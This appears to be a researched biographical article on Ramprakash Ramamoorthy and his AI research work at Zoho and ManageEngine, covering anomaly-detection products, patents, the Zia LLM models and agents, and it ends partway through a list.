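# Ramprakash Ramamoorthy: a career in AI research at Zoho and ManageEngine

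## Who is Ramprakash Ramamoorthy, and how did he rise from intern to director?

Ramprakash Ramamoorthy is the director of AI research at Zoho Corporation, a private software company based in Chennai, India. He heads its central AI team, which supplies AI features to two product lines: Zoho, business applications for tasks such as sales, finance and customer support, and ManageEngine, software for corporate IT departments. He joined the company as an intern in 2011 and has stayed since. Colleagues call him "Ramp", and interviewers often call him "Ram".

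Dell's *The Difference Between AI Pilots and AI That Scales*, an undated article about the servers Zoho uses for its AI work, quotes him as director of AI research and is probably the newest confirmation of his post. It credits Zoho with more than 150 million users, a figure Zoho announced on 18 February 2026, so it was published on or after that date. Annand and Randall's *From Digital Maturity to AI Value* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Hitting stride with AppOS, AI and low-code automation at ZohoDay 2026* (2026), both accounts of Zoho's yearly event for industry analysts, give him the same title.

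The exception is Frost & Sullivan's *How Zoho is building contextual privacy first AI for real business workflows* (2026), an analyst's write-up of an interview at the same event, which calls him "Head of Zoho Labs". Zoho Labs is the company's research group. In a Zoho staff profile from about 2023, he said that he led AI research and headed the central AI team, but described himself only as "part of Zoho Labs". He may have taken on the whole group since then. But two other analyst firms met him at the same event and recorded the narrower title, so "Head of Zoho Labs" looks more like an interviewer's shorthand than a promotion.

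### The company he joined

Sridhar Vembu, two of his siblings and three friends founded the company in 1996 as AdventNet. According to the accounting firm EY's short profile *Sridhar Vembu*, the company launched its ManageEngine line in 2003 and its online applications under the Zoho name in 2005. Vembu renamed the whole company Zoho Corporation in 2009, two years before Ramamoorthy arrived.

Zoho was then a much smaller business. *Dr. Sridhar Vembu*, an undated award citation from IIT Madras, Vembu's old university, gives a figure of over 3,000 employees. Zoho (2026) reported 19,000 in its thirtieth-anniversary statement, along with more than 90 offices in 28 countries and more than one million paying customers. Forrester's *ZohoDay 2026* (2026) repeats the headline figures from the company's opening session and adds a count of over 60 applications. These are Zoho's own numbers, and outsiders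 have little to check them against, because the company grew without outside investors and, as SiliconANGLE's correspondent remarked, discloses little about its finances.

On 13 October 2026, Vembu wrote that Zoho had not increased its headcount for 18 months and could not give its usual pay rise that year, according to Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically*. He blamed the cost of AI, including a fourfold rise in server prices, and an uncertain outlook for software.

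ManageEngine sells products to IT teams for areas such as IT service delivery, security and the management of "endpoints" (the laptops, phones and other devices that employees use). Its undated *Company factsheet* lists more than 60 products, over 5,000 employees and 280,000 client organisations. It names Vembu as chief executive, so it dates from before January 2025.

Zoho Labs serves both Zoho and ManageEngine. Ramamoorthy told Frost & Sullivan that, unlike a conventional research lab, it takes on problems that many of the company's products share and works with the product teams to build solutions that others in the company can reuse. In the Zoho profile, he described his job as helping the product leaders of Zoho and ManageEngine add AI to their products. At the time, his team was based in Chennai, Coimbatore and Tenkasi in India, and in Querétaro, Mexico.

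In January 2025 the top of the company changed. Vembu gave up the post of group chief executive and became chief scientist, a role that Sivapriyan, in *Sridhar Vembu steps down as Zoho Corp CEO*, described as newly created. Inc42's *Zoho’s Sridhar Vembu Steps Down From CEO Role To Focus On R&D* sets out the rest of the reshuffle:

- Shailesh Davey, a co-founder, became group chief executive.
- Rajesh Ganesan took charge of ManageEngine.
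- Mani Vembu, Sridhar's brother and until then chief operating officer, took charge of the Zoho.com division.
- Tony Thomas, another co-founder, took charge of Zoho in the United States.

Mani Vembu told the analyst Jason Bloomberg (2026), in *Zoho CEO Mani Vembu*, that he was CEO of the Zoho division, which is a different job from Davey's. Press reports sometimes call him simply Zoho's chief executive. The founder, Sridhar Vembu, cited recent developments in AI as one reason for his move to full-time research, which includes Ramamoorthy's field. Ramamoorthy's title did not change in the reshuffle.

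### From college computers to the internship

Early on, Ramamoorthy practiced on computers after hours at the college where his grandfather taught chemistry. As a student, he wrote web applications for his university. No reliable public biography of him lists his university, degree or year of graduation.

Ramamoorthy began an internship at Zoho in 2011, hoping to work on mobile software. Before that, his manager wanted him to do a project in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He went on to make his career in that field.

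Accounts of that first year differ in emphasis. *ManageEngine eyes new growth avenues via AI, ML solutions*, a report in the Chennai newspaper DT Next, says he joined as "the first intern for the AI experiment of Zoho", which suggests that the company had a plan and found someone to carry it out. In the Zoho profile, he called it a humble project that he had initiated himself, as an intern and the only engineer. IT Brief UK's *Zoho's AI Director discusses right-sizing AI for business needs*, from November 2024, describes him as "a lone researcher in 2011". The story of the manager's request partly reconciles these versions, since the manager chose the subject and Ramamoorthy worked on it alone. More than 100 engineers were working on it by the time of the Zoho profile.

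### His titles

The evidence for Ramamoorthy's years between intern and director is mostly short descriptions of his role by event organisers, journalists and the company, several of them undated.

Two of his titles, both from ManageEngine, are the hardest to date. On a press page, ManageEngine called him Director of Research. That page also lists Sridhar Vembu as chief executive and mentions an honour he received in 2021, so it dates from between 2021 and January 2025. On an author page, ManageEngine called Ramamoorthy Product Director, AI & Machine Learning, Zoho Labs. The paragraph under each title is almost word for word the same, and in both he leads the company's work on AI and blockchain (shared, tamper-resistant digital ledgers). The two titles therefore probably date from around the same time, and there is no good reason to treat either as a promotion from the other.

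He may have held his present title by then too. Solutions Review, a technology publisher, listed him as Director of AI Research of Zoho Corporation with "11+ years" of experience, which suggests a date of about 2022 if the count starts in 2011. The earliest source with a firm date is ITVARNews' *Transforming India's Cloud Landscape with AI*, an interview from June 2024. A month later, the conference organiser Foundry listed him as Director, AI Research, at ManageEngine, not Zoho. He is unlikely to have changed divisions in between. Foundry's event was a security conference for IT executives, the kind of people who buy ManageEngine's products, so the simplest explanation is that the name of his employer varies with the audience.

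| Date | Title or description | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Intern and sole engineer on the AI project | Zoho; DT Next for the year |
| Between 2021 and January 2025 | Director of Research, ManageEngine | ManageEngine |
| Undated, probably the same period | Product Director, AI & Machine Learning, Zoho Labs | ManageEngine |
| Undated, perhaps 2022 | Director of AI Research, Zoho Corporation | Solutions Review |
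| June 2024 | Director of AI Research, Zoho Corporation | ITVARNews |
| July 2024 | Director, AI Research, ManageEngine | Foundry |
| February 2026 | Director of AI research, Zoho Labs | SiliconANGLE |
| March 2026 | Head of Zoho Labs | Frost & Sullivan |
| February 2026 or later | Director of AI research, Zoho Corp. | Dell |

The table has a gap covering the decade after 2011. In 2019, USENIX, an association for computing professionals, introduced him as the leader of Zoho's AI efforts and said he had been instrumental in setting up its AI platform from scratch, but it gave no formal title. It is unknown when he stopped being an intern or when he first managed people.

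### When the AI work began

The sources also disagree about when Zoho's AI work started. According to Analytics India Magazine's *How Zoho Leveraged AI to Script A Unique Success Story*, Ramamoorthy has led it since 2011, and another article in the magazine dates the company's first steps in data science to the same year. Other accounts say ManageEngine's AI work began in 2013 and the labs in about 2014. Dell's article describes an AI stack built over 14 years, which implies a start in 2012 if counted back from 2026. Jason Bloomberg (2025) gives the latest date in *Zoho Brings Agents to its Cross-Portfolio AI-Infused Platform*, a post written for Zoho. He writes that the company first launched Zia, its AI assistant, in 2015 and turned it into a conversational assistant across its applications in 2018.

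Most of this disagreement disappears if each date refers to a different event. He could have started the project as an intern in 2011, a division could have taken it up in 2013, a research group could have formed around it in 2014, and a separately named product could have reached customers in 2015. He has been "leading" the effort since 2011 only in the sense that he was at first the only person working on it. If the date for the labs is right, Zoho Labs did not yet exist when he was an intern, so he cannot have joined it as one, though a quick reading of his biographies might suggest he did.

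The speaker biographies offer a partial check on when he started. USENIX's 2019 biography credits him with "8+ years" of building AI at Zoho, which implies a start in 2011 or earlier. IT Brief UK's interviewer described a 13-year journey in November 2024, which also points to 2011. Foundry's figure of "12+ years" in July 2024 implies a start by mid-2012, which is compatible with 2011. VentureBeat's figure of 11 years is undated, so it can't be used to check the start date.

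This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the biographies very likely descend from one text that the company sends out and updates now and then. They share whole phrases, including "a rich" before the number of years of experience and "level-headed approach to emerging technologies". In the version used by both Foundry and CIOCAN, an association of Canadian chief information officers, he has more than 12 years of experience building AI "at ManageEngine" and set up ManageEngine's AI platform from scratch. Counting back from July 2024, that would put the start of ManageEngine's AI work in 2012 at the latest, a year before the date usually given. Solutions Review's version of the same sentences has Zoho in both places, so someone seems to have swapped the company name in the shared text without changing the number of years.

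The best-supported date for Ramamoorthy's own start is therefore 2011. DT Next and IT Brief UK both give that year, based on interviews with him, and it is consistent with the timing implied by the 2019 biography. The later years more likely relate to ManageEngine, the labs and Zia.

### Promotion from within

Long careers are common at Zoho. The people who took over in January 2025 were all insiders, and Ganesan had spent more than 20 years developing software at the company before he ran ManageEngine. Of the two regional directors on ManageEngine's press page, one had been with the company for over 20 years and the other since 2003. Zoho also trains some recruits through Zoho Schools, a two-year programme offered as an alternative to a university degree. In a Zoho staff profile, a teacher there estimated that almost 15% of the workforce had come through the schools and said that a good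 number of former students were now managers. Ramamoorthy went to university instead, but he joined a company that was used to training people after they joined.

Ramamoorthy explains his rise mainly in terms of patience. In the Zoho profile, he said the company's culture had taught him to go deeply into a problem and think long-term. He and his colleagues constantly tried out technologies, and some attempts failed quickly, but he said these never felt like low points because the company provided a "safety net". He was speaking on his employer's website, where criticism would be unlikely, but he made much the same point to IT Brief UK, saying that Zoho had grown tremendously while keeping its commitment to "bold experiments and the long game".

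The blockchain work lends that claim some support. ManageEngine's biographies had named him as the leader of the company's blockchain efforts, and Analytics India Magazine reported plans to double the investment in them. But the work did not find a market. Ramamoorthy told IT Brief UK that the principles of blockchain were beautiful but did not suit business customers, and DT Next adds that those customers had no clear idea what they would use it for. Ramamoorthy kept his job as director, and the team moved into cryptography, the study of how to keep data secret and secure, where he said it was putting the same skills to productive use.

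## What team and products did he build before large language models?

Before large language models (LLMs), Ramamoorthy's team built smaller models that each did one job, such as spotting an unusual login or choosing a technician for a support request. LLMs are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and generate language. Zoho's co-founder Shailesh Davey told DT Next that earlier deep-learning models had fewer than 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 500 billion for an LLM.

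### A supplier to the product teams

Ramamoorthy said in an Analytics India Magazine interview from the pandemic years, *Companies Should Build An R&D-First Culture*, that his AI staff of nearly 100 engineers worked in three groups. One used statistical machine learning to find patterns in numbers such as server loads. Another worked on computer vision, for images and scanned documents, and the third on natural language processing, for text and speech.

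The central team provides its models through APIs, which let one program request a result from another. A ticketing tool, for example, can send the text of a complaint and get back its likely topic, so the tool's developers don't need to build their own model.

In an interview with Desai, in *Inside ManageEngine's R&D push to leverage AI for business*, Ramamoorthy said Zoho Labs also had a database group and a hardware group. The hardware group used FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, to speed up the AI models and databases. He has not claimed the work of either group as his own.

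Several of Ramamoorthy's colleagues led their own areas of AI. P Satya Madhuri was in charge of cloud AI for network monitoring, and Malini Christina Raj was in charge of AI for web security and log management, according to the speaker notes for their conference talk with Ramamoorthy, *AI from Labs to Production* (Ramamoorthy, Madhuri and Raj, 2019). *Ramkumar Govindarajan*, a profile on the Indian government portal IndiaAI, credits Govindarajan with leading language processing at Zoho since 2017 and building the platform behind its machine translation and text correction. Ramamoorthy ran the wider team, but Govindarajan was more directly responsible for the language features of those years.

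### Billions of requests

Zoho measures the use of its AI in requests, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. Solutions Review's author biography, *Ramprakash Ramamoorthy*, and his staff profile at Zoho both give more than 5 billion a month. Analytics India Magazine gives 100 million a day (about 3 billion a month). destinationCRM's *Prashanth PVK Krishnaswami of Zoho* gives a later count of more than 16 billion in half a year (about 2.7 billion a month), up 50% on the year before.

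| Period | Figure as published | Approximate monthly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps 2022 | Over 5 billion a month | 5 billion | Solutions Review |
| Probably late 2022 or early 2023 | 100 million a day | 3 billion | Analytics India Magazine |
| About 2023 | Over 5 billion a month | 5 billion | Zoho |
| First half of a year, apparently 2025 | Over 16 billion in six months | 2.7 billion | destinationCRM |

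If the 50% growth is right, the rate in early 2024 was only about 1.8 billion a month, roughly a third of what Ramamoorthy had reported about a year earlier. Use of Zoho's AI is unlikely to have fallen that far. The later count may leave out ManageEngine or use a narrower definition of a request.

A request count measures how much work the servers do, not how many people use the features or whether the results are good. Much of the traffic may involve no person at all. For example, if a monitoring product checked 20 measurements on a server every five minutes and sent each one to an AI model, that server would make 172,800 requests in a 30-day month. About 29,000 such servers would make 5 billion.

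### Learning what is normal for each hour

Anomaly detection means finding measurements that differ from what one would expect from past data. IT departments traditionally set a fixed limit and got an alert when a measurement crossed it. In the pandemic-era interview, Ramamoorthy objected that the same limit cannot suit both Monday at 9 a.m. and Saturday at 3 a.m. His team's models learn from past behaviour what is normal at each time and adjust the limit accordingly.

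Here is an example of the difference, with invented numbers. Suppose a server's load over the whole week has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings spread around the mean) of 25. A simple rule based on the bell curve might raise an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, which here is 115. If the load is a percentage, no reading can reach that limit. A load of 50 at 3 a.m. on Saturday is only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so it raises no alert. But if the load at that hour has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the limit for that hour is 24, and a reading of 50 is almost 12 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering the all-week limit to 60 would still miss the Saturday reading, and it would cause a false alarm every Monday morning if the normal load then is 80.

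A growing company's servers get busier from month to month, so hourly baselines alone aren't enough. The software has to separate the long-term trend from the repeating cycle, which statisticians call seasonality even when it lasts only a week. Zoho's *How Forecasting Works* explains how Zoho Analytics, the company's reporting tool, does this. The tool fills each gap in the data with the average of the values on either side, and stops if more than 40% of the values are missing. It then checks for trend, seasonality and randomness, and uses the result to choose a forecasting model.

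Someone normally has to configure such forecasting methods. In their US patent *Time series forecasting*, Penumarthi, Ramamoorthy and Davey (2024) sought forecasts that would work at large scale, in any field and with no set-up. Penumarthi is almost certainly the P Satya Madhuri who ran AI for network monitoring.

Zoho's *Anomaly Detection* lists robust principal component analysis (RPCA) among the methods for finding anomalies in Zoho Analytics. In its textbook form, RPCA takes a table of readings, M, which might have a row for each week and a column for each hour, and splits it into two parts, M = L + S. L contains the weeks' shared pattern, and S is zero except for a few large departures from that pattern, which are the possible anomalies. Because the extreme readings go into S, they don't distort the estimate of what is normal.

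### Security alerts

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) applies the same idea to security. Conventional security software compares events with known signs of attack, so it can miss a new method, or an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. UEBA learns how each user and each machine normally behaves and flags departures. ManageEngine's *Understanding User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, a guide to its Log360 security product, explains that the software needs at least a day of past data to start and two weeks to work effectively. It then looks for anomalies of three kinds:

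- Time: an employee who usually logs on between 9 and 10 a.m. does so at 5 a.m.
- Count: a user who normally runs about three commands on a database runs more than 20.
- Pattern: a user logs on to a machine for the first time.

Log360 uses RPCA for times and counts, and a Markov chain for patterns. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next event depends only on the current one. If, say, 2% of a user's logons lead to the customer database and 1% of those visits end with a download to a USB stick, the chance that a logon leads to both is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. A basic Markov chain ignores the time of day, so the software needs another method to detect the 5 a.m. logon.

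Each anomaly adds to a risk score, and Log360 scores different kinds of attack separately. Ten failed logons followed by a success point strongly to a hijacked account, but only weakly to a dishonest employee, who would know the password. An administrator can open a score to see the unusual actions behind it and judge whether they were malicious. This is a simple version of the "explanation-ready AI" that Ramamoorthy has named as one of the team's investments.

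ManageEngine claims that the method produces fewer false alarms than fixed rules, but its guide gives no measurements. The method could also miss an intruder who is already active during those first two weeks, because the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline. Trea's *Shailesh Kumar Davey*, a list of the co-founder's patents, includes a 2021 application for UEBA that names Raj as the first inventor, so she probably had a large part in its design.

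### Outages, tickets and receipts

Many anomalies cause no harm, so IT staff need to know which ones will get worse. Two ManageEngine monitoring tools, OpManager and Site24x7, also try to predict incidents. IPqwery's *Zoho Corporation*, an index of the company's patents and trademarks, lists a patent application by Penumarthi, Ramamoorthy and Davey for predicting whether and when a current anomaly will turn into an outage. With enough warning, an administrator can reconfigure the network, add equipment or take other steps to prevent it. The application's abstract gives no success rate.

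In root-cause analysis, the software looks back through the anomalies for the one that caused a fault. For example, a failing disk can slow down a database, which then makes a website time out, and all three may set off alerts. The earliest anomaly is not always the cause, which may be why Ramamoorthy also listed "causal AI", a set of methods for telling causes from coincidences, among the team's interests. He told DT Next that the products had since gone from predicting problems to recommending solutions.

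The language group's work went into ServiceDesk Plus, which IT departments use to handle help requests. According to Desai, the software identifies what a request is about and assigns it to the right technician. ManageEngine also added chatbots to its service-desk products. Ramamoorthy described a similar feature for Zoho Desk, the company's customer-support application. The feature shows the support engineer a customer's history next to a possible solution from the knowledge base or similar past tickets.

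Computer vision helped check customers' identities online and read receipts. In Futurum Group's *Zoho's Strategy for Tackling AI Challenges in the Enterprise*, Ramamoorthy called the receipt reader a narrow model. An employee photographs a receipt, the model extracts the details and the software sends them on. An administrator still has to approve the expense, which Ramamoorthy said takes context, such as whether the employee usually spends that much in that region.

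### What became of the blockchain work

Ramamoorthy told Analytics India Magazine that the blockchain team moved into cryptography because most business software serves a single company and does not need a shared ledger. He said such ledgers suit tasks that already involve separate parties, such as audits and electronic signatures. The team turned to "proof of existence", which is evidence that a given item existed at a given time.

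He did not describe Zoho's method, but the standard one starts with a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A timestamping service records the fingerprint with the date. Anyone who has the file can later compute its fingerprint, and a match shows that the file existed in that form by the recorded date. It does not show who wrote the file or whether the contents are true. Without a shared ledger, users must trust whoever keeps the timestamps.

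Later patent applications that name Ramamoorthy go further into cryptography. A 2024 application describes online voting with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a yes vote is 1 and a no vote is 0, the system can add the encrypted votes into an encrypted total. A dishonest voter might submit an encrypted 100, so the system first runs a calculation that keeps valid votes usable and cancels invalid ones. A 2025 application uses related methods to pick the winner of an auction.

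### Removing personal data

Ramamoorthy told Analytics India Magazine that, before training a baseline model, the team uses a detector to find and remove personally identifiable information, such as names, from the data. Once live, the model adapts to the behaviour of individual users, and he said that the team "completely" anonymises this stage. He added that Zoho keeps access logs, reviews who has access and processes data only in the corresponding data centre. A Zoho patent application on masking personal information, published in 2023, lists his colleague Sujatha S. Iyer as the first inventor.

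He gave no figure for how much personal information the detector misses and cited no outside audit. Removing names may not be enough to protect someone's identity, since a job title, a town and a date can together identify them. The claim about personalisation is harder to assess, because a model that adapts to one person has to know which records belong to that person. If Zoho replaces the name with a code, that is pseudonymisation, which protects people less than anonymisation. Zoho can hardly anonymise UEBA alerts, because they are of little use to an administrator who can't see whose account is at risk.

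The magazine adds that leaving out personal identifiers makes the models largely free from bias, but a model can still be biased if it learns from details such as postcodes, which often correlate with income or ethnicity.

In August 2025, he said in Dataquest's *Why Enterprise AI won't be Plug-and-Play* that Zoho trains its models separately for each customer, which would keep one customer's data from influencing another's results. This is hard to reconcile with a shared baseline model, unless he meant only the later stage of training.

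### Patents and papers

Patent Leaderboard credits Ramamoorthy with five issued US patents. The forecasting patent by Penumarthi and colleagues is one, and the outage-prediction patent that Zoho received in January 2025 is probably another, because he is named on a pending application with the same title. IPqwery lists six pending applications that name him. They cover forecasting, outages, voting, auctions, extracting names and values from scanned forms, and tracing leaked documents. The tracing method slightly changes the widths of words, lines or spaces to hide a code that identifies the user responsible for the leak.

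Ramamoorthy is not the first-named inventor on any of the six patents. The order has no legal significance in the United States, but specialists such as Penumarthi are listed first, which is consistent with Ramamoorthy's role as head of a team. Davey, who is senior to Ramamoorthy, is also named on all six, so a person's name on a Zoho patent is weak evidence of how much of the work they did.

The preprint server arXiv appears to hold no paper by Ramamoorthy, and his 2019 USENIX contribution was a talk.

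## What was his part in Zoho's own language models and agents?

Ramamoorthy was director of AI research when Zoho launched Zia LLM, its own family of language models, and he did much of the technical explaining in public. Mani Vembu, who runs the Zoho division, and Raju Vegesna, the company's chief evangelist, also spoke for the project. There is no published account of which parts of the models Ramamoorthy designed himself.

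### From OpenAI's models to Zia LLM

In early 2023, Zoho let customers connect its products to OpenAI's models with their own API keys, the codes that identify which account to bill for each request. It began training its own model in the middle of that year. In late 2023, it began hosting open models, which anyone can download and run, in its own data centres. Customers could then use an LLM without sending their data to another company.

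Zoho's executives give different accounts of whether the company used open models before it began work on its own. Vegesna said that work on Zia LLM began before open models were available, according to Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM*. Mani Vembu told Forbes India that Zoho used open models first, and learned from them that models of 3 or 7 billion parameters could handle jobs such as summarising emails and support tickets. Both may be right if Zoho started training before it tried open models and settled on the sizes afterwards.

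Zoho announced Zia LLM on 17 July 2025, after five iterations, in sizes of 1.3, 2.6 and 7 billion parameters. "We didn't just fine-tune an open model," Ramamoorthy told Agarwal (2025), in *Zoho's $20-mn AI bet*. Fine-tuning means adjusting a model that someone else has already trained, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Zoho's undated product page, *Zia LLM*, describes the design as similar to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

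Customers could not use the models yet. Zoho was still testing them inside the company and planned a general release for the end of 2025.

### Data, chips and money

Ramamoorthy and Mani Vembu told Agarwal that Zoho had used no customer data in training. Ramamoorthy has named curating the training data as one of the difficulties, and excluding customer data made it harder. A language model for business needs to be trained on emails, invoices and support tickets, and most of those on Zoho's servers belong to its customers. Agarwal reports that the company used open-source and publicly available datasets, whereas Zoho mentions "public and proprietary" ones. The proprietary data could be text that Zoho wrote or bought.

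Invented details in email summaries were another difficulty. A language model produces likely text, which may include details that are not in the email.

Ramamoorthy said the hardware gave his team more trouble than the training itself. Zoho waited six months for Nvidia's chips. In SecurityBrief Australia's *Zoho backs smaller enterprise LLMs for AI future* (2025), he added that geographical limits on imports had left Zoho's data centres outside the United States short of chips. Once the chips arrived, the team had to make them work together. Typically, each chip processes a different batch of text, and the chips combine their corrections to the model before the next step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Ramamoorthy credited Nvidia's engineers with helping set up the system. Dell's customer story, *Advancing enterprise and agentic AI to deliver exceptional customer experiences*,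 lists Dell servers, Nvidia's fast network switches and Nvidia's NeMo software for building models.

According to Zoho's product page, the final 7-billion-parameter model took 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips 50 days to train, and the training datasets for the family ranged from 2 to 4 trillion tokens. These figures are consistent. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 1.7 × 10²³ operations for 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Each chip would have needed to perform about 300 trillion operations a second, roughly 30% of the H100's advertised maximum, which is normal for this kind of work. Agarwal gives 256 chips, perhaps the number Zoho had for the whole project.

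Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that Zoho had spent $20 million with Nvidia "over the last year", but the period was probably longer. In October 2024, Zoho (2024) announced that it had invested more than $10 million in Nvidia's technology over the previous year and planned to invest another $10 million in the next. Unless spending ran well ahead of that plan, the $20 million was spread over about two years.

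The final training run accounts for little of this. It used 153,600 chip-hours, which would cost about $460,000 at an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour. The rest of the money must have gone on things such as buying chips, earlier versions of the models and the computers that answer customers' requests.

### Right-sizing

Right-sizing is Ramamoorthy's term for giving each task the smallest model that does it well. He told SecurityBrief Australia that a company doesn't need an LLM to find an anomaly or the best time to contact a customer. A purpose-built model can do either job with less data and computing. He told Frost & Sullivan that in Zoho's products the LLM often only summarises or handles the conversation, while specialised models do much of the underlying work. For example, one of the older anomaly detectors could flag an overloaded server, and the LLM could then explain the alert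 in a sentence.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between a small LLM and a large one. To answer quickly, a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a billion take 2 GB, according to *Understanding Quantization and Precision*, a teaching guide from UW-Madison Data Science. Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse.

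| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB | 0.65 GB |
| 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 50 GB |

An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so the 7-billion-parameter model fits on one with plenty of room for the text it is processing. A 100-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs at least three. It also does about 14 times as much arithmetic per token if it uses all its parameters.

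Ramamoorthy has conceded that bigger models are better, so his case for small ones rests on cost and holds only for tasks that they do well enough. He argued that business software supplies so much context that a model with 7 billion parameters is "generative enough" and "bound to the context". The first claim is plausible for summarising a support ticket, where the facts are already in the text. The second is too strong, because a small model can still ignore its context, as the invented details in the email summaries suggest.

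Zoho customers could still choose models from OpenAI and others, and Vegesna told Constellation Research that Zia LLM would be one option among several.

### Performance claims

Zoho's product page claims that its largest model outperforms Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and matches the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 "across key benchmarks". Two analysts who covered the launch rated it less favorably. Bellamkonda (2025), in *Zoho Joins Major AI Players by Launching Zia LLM*, called it on a par with Llama 2 and similar to Llama 3. Techaisle's *Is Zoho's AI Gambit a Masterstroke or a March into a Quagmire?* placed it above Llama 2 but not yet at the level of Llama 3.

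These interpretations rest on Zoho's own results, and no independent test seems to have appeared. Even if Zoho's interpretation is right, the achievement was modest, because Meta had released Llama 2 two years before the launch and Llama 3 fifteen months before it, and much stronger open models were available by then. The comparison supports Zoho's claim that it could train a competent small model, but doesn't show that the model was better for customers than a free one of the same size.

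Zoho also launched two speech-recognition models, for English and Hindi. *Zoho Bets Big on AI with Proprietary Large Language Model, Agents* (Baruah, 2025) reports the company's claim that they scored "up to 75 per cent better" than comparable models on standard tests. That figure is the best result, and the claim does not specify the measure. If it was the share of words the model gets wrong, a fall from 8% to 2% would count as 75% better. Techaisle adds that Zoho's model has 0.2 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for OpenAI's Whisper, and performs as well or better in Zoho's comparison. That would be a good example of right-sizing, but the launch reports do not connect Ramamoorthy with the speech work.

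### Permissions and agents

An LLM can use a company's records only if software supplies them. When an employee asks a question, the software searches for relevant records and sends them to the model with the question. Ramamoorthy told Frost & Sullivan that Zoho's models and agents can reach only what the user already has permission to see. If a sales representative asks for a colleague's salary, the search should find nothing, so the model would have no figure to reveal.

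This protection works only if customer records stay out of the training data, because a model may repeat that data to anyone who asks. It also depends on each customer's administrators setting permissions correctly. If a salary file is mistakenly open to all staff, an AI assistant makes it easier to find.

AI agents can also call other software. Ramamoorthy compared an LLM without agents to a PC "that's not connected to anything", and agents to its internet connection. If a customer asks where an order is, for example, the model chooses "look up order" from a list of available actions and writes a request with the order number. The software checks the permissions, runs the request and returns the result. The model then replies to the customer or chooses another action.

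At the launch, Zoho offered ready-made agents and Zia Agent Studio, a tool that let customers build their own from more than 700 actions, according to Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Zoho Unveils Zia LLM, No‑Code Agent Studio, and Open Agent Interoperability*. Zoho also adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to other software. Through it, outside agents could use actions from more than 15 Zoho applications, within the user's permissions.

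An agent's mistake can do more harm than a wrong answer, since the agent may already have acted on it. According to Techaisle, additional language models check responses before the user receives them, and customers can require a person to step in, as safeguards. Zoho also planned to give each agent its own ID so that a company could trace the agent's actions.

In September 2025, Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that adoption was growing fastest in banking and finance, where agents could check the documents in a loan application, and slowest in healthcare, because of privacy and regulation. He also saw good adoption among very small businesses and large enterprises, but not among mid-sized companies. He gave no figures, and Zoho's agents were still in early access.

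### The legal help desk

The most specific result he has reported is a productivity gain of 20 to 30%, "nothing more than that", at Zoho's own legal help desk. The desk was overloaded as Zoho won larger customers, so the company deployed AI there. He gave the example of a support worker who goes from 10 tickets a day to 12.

He later told Frost & Sullivan that giving users a chatbot was not enough, and that the gains came after Zoho connected the AI to information about who was available, the customer's history, the structure of the organisation and the steps of the work. This improved ticket routing, which Zoho's software already did before LLMs, so the new language model may not account for all of the improvement. The claim is modest enough to be believable, though he did not say how long the trial lasted, how many people took part or whether the quality of the answers changed.

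### What followed by December 2026

Zoho had promised larger models soon after the launch. Bellamkonda reported plans for one with 32 billion parameters in 2025, and Techaisle expected one with 70 billion that year. Zoho also planned one with 100 billion, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. None of these appears to have shipped by December 2026. Dell's 2026 article still lists only the original three sizes, and Frost & Sullivan wrote in March 2026 of a "current family of smaller models". Zoho had little reason to keep quiet about a larger model after promising one, though it could have put one into its products without announcing it.

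In June 2026, Gadget's *ManageEngine puts Zia Agents to work* (2026) reported that Zia Agents were now available across ManageEngine's products. A "master" agent can divide a complex job among several specialised ones, and administrators can limit what the agents do and review a record of their actions. Rajesh Ganesan, ManageEngine's chief executive, argued, much as Ramamoorthy does, that the most advanced general models are often inefficient for a specialised field such as corporate IT.

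ManageEngine launched more than 30 agents in China that October and planned to have over 100 by the end of the year, according to the Chinese news report *零Token使用成本* ("Zero token cost", 财经网, 2026). The company claimed the agents cut the average time to fix a fault by 40 to 60%, a much bolder claim than Ramamoorthy's for the help desk. The report does not explain how ManageEngine measured this. Customers pay nothing extra for tokens when the agents run on Zia LLM. Hou Kangning, Zoho's president in China, said the company covers that cost.

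On 23 September 2026, Zoho launched Zia Chat, which lets employees find information, analyse data and resolve support issues across its applications in a single conversation. According to Rediff's *Zoho Launches AI-Powered Zia Chat And Industry-Specific SaaS Solutions* (2026), the aim is to "commoditise intelligence" without high token costs for customers. A year earlier, Ramamoorthy had said that Zoho would never offer its LLM through a chatbot, but he was ruling out a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT, whereas Zia Chat is a tool for business data. His part in Zia Chat and in ManageEngine's agents is unclear.

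Someone has to pay for all this use. At the 2025 launch, Ramamoorthy told Agarwal that Zoho was willing to "absorb the cost" until customers saw the value, and that pricing would follow. Kirkpatrick expected Zoho to include a limited number of tokens in its subscriptions and charge for heavier use. Over the following year the cost became harder to absorb:

- In June 2026, Sridhar Vembu said that Zoho would invest in areas such as data curation but would not join the industry's spending spree, as reported in Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026).
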